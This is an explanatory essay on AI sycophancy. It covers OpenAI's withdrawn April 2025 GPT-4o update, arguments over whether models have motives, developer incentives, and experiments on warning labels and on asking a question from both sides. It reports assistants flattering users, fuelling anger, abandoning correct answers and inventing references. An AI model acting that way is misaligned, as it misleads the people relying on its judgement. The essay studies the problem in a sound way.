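User ratings seem to have helped make an update to ChatGPT so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

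The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People who click these buttons are rating answers to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement favours agreement most.

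The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the ones it used before releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". A trial like this is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a fault that users enjoy will improve the results.

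By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found that statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one of 2 May.

Both statements are OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't easily check its claims about reward signals. But the account is not especially flattering to the company, which admits that it overrode its testers' doubts because users liked the model.

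In its first statement, OpenAI called the withdrawn version's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A disingenuous person says things he doesn't quite believe for a reason he doesn't mention, and it is doubtful whether a language model can do that.

### Is there a motive anywhere?

Jones defined ingratiation as behaviour that someone designs to make a particular person like him, while concealing that purpose. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a language model can't have such a purpose because, unlike a sycophant who wants to gain an advantage, it has no interests and no idea what an advantage is. They prefer to call models "complacent", meaning that they let users' claims go unchallenged. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, likewise treat human sycophancy as deliberate social manoeuvring and AI sycophancy as a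 by-product of training and design.

Germani and Spitale worry that people who think of the model as a flatterer will blame its character and ignore what its developer rewarded. This seems reasonable. If they are right about models, an assistant isn't ingratiating itself when it agrees, however much it seems to be.

"Complacent" is too mild for some of what assistants do, though. The word fits an assistant that lets a false claim pass. But the assistants Sharma and colleagues tested sometimes apologised for a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one, which is more active, as is urging an angry user to act on impulse. In ordinary use, "complacent" also describes a self-satisfied person, so it doesn't entirely avoid the comparison with people.

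Germani and Spitale write that human raters had rewarded cheerful answers in the case of the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI itself pointed to feedback from ChatGPT's users. The difference matters because users are also customers, and their approval is worth money to the company.

The developer is therefore the obvious place to look for a motive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because users prefer agreeable assistants. Germani and Spitale also allow that a developer can be a real sycophant who uses a complacent model to keep customers comfortable, and that agreement may be economically rational for a company that depends on engagement.

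A developer who did this deliberately, without telling users, would nearly meet Jones's definition. The main difference is that the developer wouldn't have a particular person in mind, just as the department store didn't when it printed its leaflet.

But the GPT-4o episode doesn't show that OpenAI had such a plan. By its own account, it wanted answers that users would like and failed to notice how much flattery this produced. OpenAI was more like the boss in Prendergast's model, who wants accurate estimates but ends up paying for ones that match her own. A company can profit from agreement without planning to. It acquires a motive if it learns that agreement keeps customers and leaves the training unchanged for that reason.

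Selection for approval could also produce agreement, as a motive would. Vonk thinks that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing. A man who has found since childhood that people like being agreed with may now agree out of habit, without any thought of gain. Similarly, training can make an assistant more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters liked.

If training works like this, an assistant's agreement should depend on who is asking, and there is good evidence that it does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement at least slightly in every model, and by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that showed little openness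 to disagreement and 14% of those that showed a lot. An assistant is more like a human flatterer than the leaflet was, in that it adapts to the person it is pleasing.

It fits the rest of Jones's definition less well. The man who agrees out of habit still enjoys being liked, whereas an assistant gains nothing from pleasing today's user. Its behaviour may also not come from a single tendency to please. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that echoing a user's false claims and praising the user are separate behaviours in language models. That is easier to explain if training rewarded two habits than if one goal produced both. This is weak evidence, however, because people may also learn to praise and to agree separately.

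Selection for approval explains the behaviour best, because it accounts for how closely the agreement fits the user without assuming that anybody planned it. A developer may still have a motive, since a company could discover that unintended agreement was good for business and keep it.

### What developers lose by agreement

Developers also have reasons to want less sycophancy. A programmer whose assistant approves faulty code will find out when the program crashes, and may switch to a competitor. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers had less reason to slant stories that readers could check, and developers should likewise have less reason to allow sycophancy in answers that users can check. If so, sycophancy should be hardest to get rid of in advice about quarrels and first novels, where users seldom learn that the assistant was wrong.

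A developer's reputation can suffer even when users enjoy the agreement. OpenAI withdrew its update although trial users had liked it. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials go well.

Developers can also change the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false claim, just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. This requires a program that can reliably recognise these answers, which is difficult when an answer misleads by omission. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically and didn't test it, but they cite earlier researchers who reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

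Results from 2026 suggest that some developers have been much more successful than others at preventing inappropriate agreement. Without a user profile, the 14 models tested by Bhattacharjee and colleagues agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, with some of the Claude models close to zero. A commercial assistant can evidently avoid most of this agreement, so the desire to keep customers doesn't make it inevitable.

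The lowest score isn't necessarily the best, though. The researchers classed none of the claims in the test messages as simply correct, so a model that challenged everything would have scored zero. Such a model would never agree with the novelist, even when he was right. All 14 models date from early 2026 or before, and the messages came from invented users, so the figures don't show how often today's assistants mislead real people.

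How a company earns money may affect how it weighs these incentives. Subscriptions give it a reason to keep customers satisfied, while advertising gives it a reason to keep them talking. An advertisement beside an answer would make the company's stake easier to see, much like the price on Joan's print. That might make users more careful about a product the assistant recommends, but it would probably do less to make the novelist doubt praise for his book, since no advertiser seems to gain from the praise.

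### Sounding trustworthy

Training on ratings also teaches assistants to give fluent, confident answers whether or not the content is right, because people like such answers. Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that this undermines the signs people use to judge whom to trust.

Among people, confidence is informative because being confident and wrong can damage a person's reputation. If a doctor is sure of her diagnosis and her patient finds out she was mistaken, he will trust her less next time. Kubsch thinks this is why the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is right that people are hard to deceive in ordinary communication. An assistant can sound as confident as the doctor without risking anything. A listener may therefore be as vigilant as ever and still misjudge its answer, because the signs he usually looks for are less reliable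 when they come from an assistant.

He can't easily check the source instead. With a person, he could ask what she stands to gain, how often she has been right and where she heard the claim. A chatbot's answer draws on more sources than the chatbot can name. Some assistants give references, but an invented reference looks like a real one. Kubsch cites a check which found that a leading model had made up 44.5% of the references in research proposals it drafted without consulting the literature. Kubsch suggests that, in place of the missing source, people imagine a speaker who matches the tone, such as an expert, and then trust or distrust that imaginary person.

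Du and colleagues point out that conversations with an assistant also lack an audience. People often flatter each other in meetings or at social gatherings, where others can see and mock it. The manager who enjoys an employee's praise may notice a colleague rolling her eyes, but the novelist usually reads the assistant's praise alone.

The contrast with people isn't quite as sharp as Kubsch makes it. The neighbour who loves every novel also loses nothing by praising confidently, because the novelist may never find out how poor her judgement is. An assistant has no interests for a listener to weigh, but the company behind it does, and it has a reputation to lose. That reputation depends on how the assistant behaves in general. OpenAI acted when an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable overall, at a time when 500 million people were using it each week. One undeserved compliment about one man's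 novel does the company almost no harm, and he is unlikely to complain because he was pleased to get it.

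## What helps people discount agreement they should not trust?

A remedy for undeserved praise has to change what people conclude as well as how they rate the source. Someone could warn the novelist that assistants tend to agree with their users, he could test his assistant himself, or its developer could make it agree less often. Any of these might lower his opinion of the assistant, but that won't help him much if he still sends off a novel that isn't ready.

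### Naming the source or naming the bias

The simplest warning is a label showing that an AI wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages supporting four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans then read one message, which was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

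The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the label made so little difference.

A label like this doesn't tell readers which way the author might be biased. Someone who learns that an AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes still doesn't know whether AI systems tend to favor or oppose the idea, so he can't tell which way to correct. Calling the AI an "expert" also suggests that it is competent. It isn't obvious that readers should have discounted these messages, since the researchers had checked the facts.

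Earlier evidence on such labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people thought a source was less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another study, people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, but people can rate an argument as weak even after it has changed their minds.

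DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, compared a vague warning about AI bias with a specific one. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, spent three rounds of conversation trying to change their minds. Before the conversation, one group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, which had no detectable effect. Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, and ChatGPT persuaded them 23% less than it persuaded people who had read nothing.

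For another group, the researchers added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Of these warnings, this one came closest to showing people a motive. It reduced persuasion by 28%, which isn't clearly different from 23%, so most of the effect seems to have come from telling people which way the machine leaned.

These warnings did change people's conclusions, but for the worse if the economists are right. About 34% of the people who read no warning completely abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest one. The participants also had a reason to welcome the warning, because it gave them grounds for keeping their opinion. A warning about sycophancy is less likely to be welcome, because it has to make people doubt a source that is on their side.

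### Warnings about sycophancy

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such a warning with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, much as in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. One group saw no warning, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The table shows, in standard deviations, how their answers differed from those of the group without a banner.

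| Banner | Moral trust | Perceived objectivity | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | under 0.08 either way | under 0.08 either way | -0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may also agree with you when you are wrong | -0.18 | -0.11 | -0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | -0.16 | -0.11 | -0.09 | -0.01 |

The two explicit warnings made people trust the assistant less and see it as less objective. These effects were statistically significant, but none of the effects in the last two columns were. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic assistant without reliably reducing its influence. They cite a similar result by Marvel and Ju on overconfidence in political discussions.

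The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effects on feeling in the right are almost as large as those on perceived objectivity, and the data are compatible with the warning reducing how far people feel in the right by up to 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would interest them, so they haven't ruled out a useful one. But even a reduction of 0.2 would be a weak defence, because the average person who saw the warning would feel less in the right than about 58% of the people who didn't.

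The warnings may have had a weak effect for several reasons. People felt as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through those feelings. They also point out that people tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves. The wording may matter too, because a reader could take "may agree" to mean one conversation in ten, when this assistant had instructions to take the user's side every time. If it sided with users regardless of who was right in only one conversation in ten, its agreement would still be fairly good evidence. A warning also doesn't supply the other person's side of the quarrel, which the replies mostly leave out.

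Inoculation goes further than a warning, because it also shows people weakened examples of misleading messages and refutes them in advance. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which inoculation put people off unreliable news sources but failed to neutralise the misinformation. Similarly, people who saw the sycophancy warnings said they were slightly less likely to use the assistant again. This offers some protection, because people who return less often will hear less flattery.

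People may do better to examine what a source tells them than to work out what kind of source it is. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, had 99 Polish students read a dialogue about exercise and mental health that was either accurate or pseudoscientific. Students who were more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge found the pseudoscience less credible, but were no better at telling that an AI had taken part in the dialogue. With only 33 students for each version, this is weak evidence. Examining what a source says also doesn't help the novelist much, because he is asking the assistant for a judgment of his book that he can't make himself.

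### Asking from both sides

He can, however, change the question and see whether the answer changes. This is easiest in a dispute. Suppose the man who walked out on his sister is 60% sure that he was in the right. His assistant sides with the user half the time regardless of the truth, and otherwise judges correctly 80% of the time. If it backs him, he should be about 69% sure, according to the formula for the conformity rate.

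He then opens a new conversation, describes the quarrel in the first person as his sister would, and asks again. If the assistant backs "her" too, the two answers cancel out and he should return to 60%. If it tells "her" that she was wrong, he can be about 86% sure, as sure as if a source that never conforms had agreed with him. An assistant that was agreeing automatically would have backed the sister, so this answer must be its real judgement.

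If he makes her case badly in this test, the assistant may reject it for that reason, so it would be better if she wrote it herself. He should also switch off any memory of earlier conversations, or the assistant might connect the two accounts.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four popular assistants on 1,000 conflicts from Reddit, presenting each conflict separately from both sides. In one, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asked whether she was wrong to go out for a "much-needed night" with colleagues. Each time, the assistant had to say whether the writer was at fault, without explaining. In this example, it told both the teenager and the mother that they were not at fault.

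The results depended heavily on how the researchers reached the assistant. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, cleared both sides in 43% of the conflicts on its website, but in 82.3% through the programming interface that software developers use. ChatGPT cleared both sides more often on its website, by 24.2 percentage points. Most researchers test models through the programming interface, so their figures may not describe the assistant that a particular person uses. That person has good reason to run the test themselves, and may not need to repeat it many times. When Klem and Peters put the same conflict to a website three times, the result was the same in 91% of cases.

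An assistant that tells two people neither was to blame isn't always being sycophantic. If it thought nobody was to blame, it had no other way to answer, and words like "much-needed" gave it slightly different facts to judge. A user who lets the assistant explain its answers can check whether it contradicted itself or sympathised with two people who both had a point.

### Hiding one's own view

A novelist can ask for a judgement before he reveals that he wrote the book or what he thinks of it. Models tend to give kinder feedback on work that users say is their own, according to earlier research cited by Naveed and Fain. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more sycophantic in reply to statements than to questions. Sycophancy increased as the user sounded more certain, and increased further when the user spoke in the first person. Turning the user's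 statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. So "Is this novel ready for publishers?" should get a more useful answer than "I'm sure my novel is ready."

Hiding his view won't help if the assistant praises every novel, whoever wrote it. To check for that, he could submit a version he has deliberately spoiled, for example by removing a chapter the ending depends on. If the assistant is just as enthusiastic, its praise for the real version is worth very little. This would be hard to try on his neighbour, who would remember the first version and might resent the trick. But an assistant that notices a missing chapter could still overlook a dull plot.

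Many users already take such precautions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who changed the assistant's standing instructions, consulted other AI systems or relied on AI less. It also lists Anthropic's advice, which includes using neutral wording, starting a new conversation and talking to someone you trust. The paper does not test whether people who take these precautions reach better conclusions.

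*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. The participants made rankings for imaginary survival situations, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then submitted final versions. They did two such tasks before a lesson and two after it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy, and then 32 people learned techniques such as leaving their assumptions out of a question and asking for criticism and evidence, while the other 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts.

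The lesson on sycophancy reduced by about three-quarters the odds that the assistant would copy a participant's wrong choices into the same places in its own ranking. But the assistant repeated wrong choices just as often overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Participants had made their own rankings before they spoke to the assistant, and if they shared them early, asking for criticism afterwards may have come too late.

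The lesson visibly changed the assistant's answers but didn't visibly improve people's conclusions. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and the comparison group had also heard about sycophancy. None of these researchers taught ordinary users to ask a question from both sides and then measured whether those users changed their minds. The case for that method rests on the arithmetic and on tests of models.

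### Making the assistant agree less

Few people will want to argue the other side every time they ask for advice, so a reliable first answer would be more convenient. Instructions can make an assistant's first answer considerably more reliable. Naveed and Fain told one version of their assistant to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. On one set of opinion questions, its answers matched the user's view 55% of the time, compared with 72% for the ordinary model. If half the answers would have matched anyway, the instructions cut the rate at which the assistant simply conformed to the user's view from about 0.43 to 0.10. If the assistant is right 80% of the time when it doesn't conform, its agreement would then be about 2.9 times as likely when the user is right as when the user is wrong, up from 1.6 times.

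Training is harder to get right. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found that instructions and further training did not easily remove some of the ways models spare users' feelings. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) examines a method that trains a model on requests for the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model will then show that behaviour only on request. On mathematical questions, the method rarely led the model to correct a user's false claim. Suppressing agreement isn't enough, because a user who is wrong also needs the right answer.

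Changing what an assistant argues can change people's conclusions. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people felt less in the right after talking to a critical assistant than after talking to an agreeable one, but the critical assistant condemned everyone. Naveed and Fain tested a more moderate change, which had no clear effect on how often people changed their opinions and lowered users' approval of the assistant. Someone who finds an accurate assistant unpleasant can switch to a more flattering one. Kubsch similarly points out that safeguards built into a system protect people only while they use it. He adds that some of these safeguards, such as explanations and displays of confidence, can make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

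An assistant can also disagree too much, which makes its criticism less informative, just as conformity makes praise less informative. Suppose an assistant objects to half of all novels regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly 80% of the time. It would be only 1.5 times as likely to object to a bad novel as to a good one, so a novelist who was 60% sure his novel was good should be 50% sure after an objection. If he took the objection for an honest opinion, he would fall to 27% and might abandon a good novel.

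Users are sometimes right, so an assistant shouldn't always hold its ground. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of telling sycophancy apart from a reasonable response to information the user has supplied. If the novelist explains that a confusing chapter is a dream, the assistant may have good reason to withdraw its complaint. Naveed and Fain tested how well their assistant resisted pressure towards wrong answers, which doesn't show how readily it would accept a correct one.

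Developers could aim for an assistant that agrees less without opposing people more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates agreeing less from opposing more by comparing an assistant that supports users with one that sets out several perspectives and another that challenges them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, recommend "calibrated friction" for moral questions, which presumably means disagreeing when there is a reason to. The test that Klem and Peters used can't measure whether an assistant does this, because one that blamed both people in every quarrel would get a perfect score.
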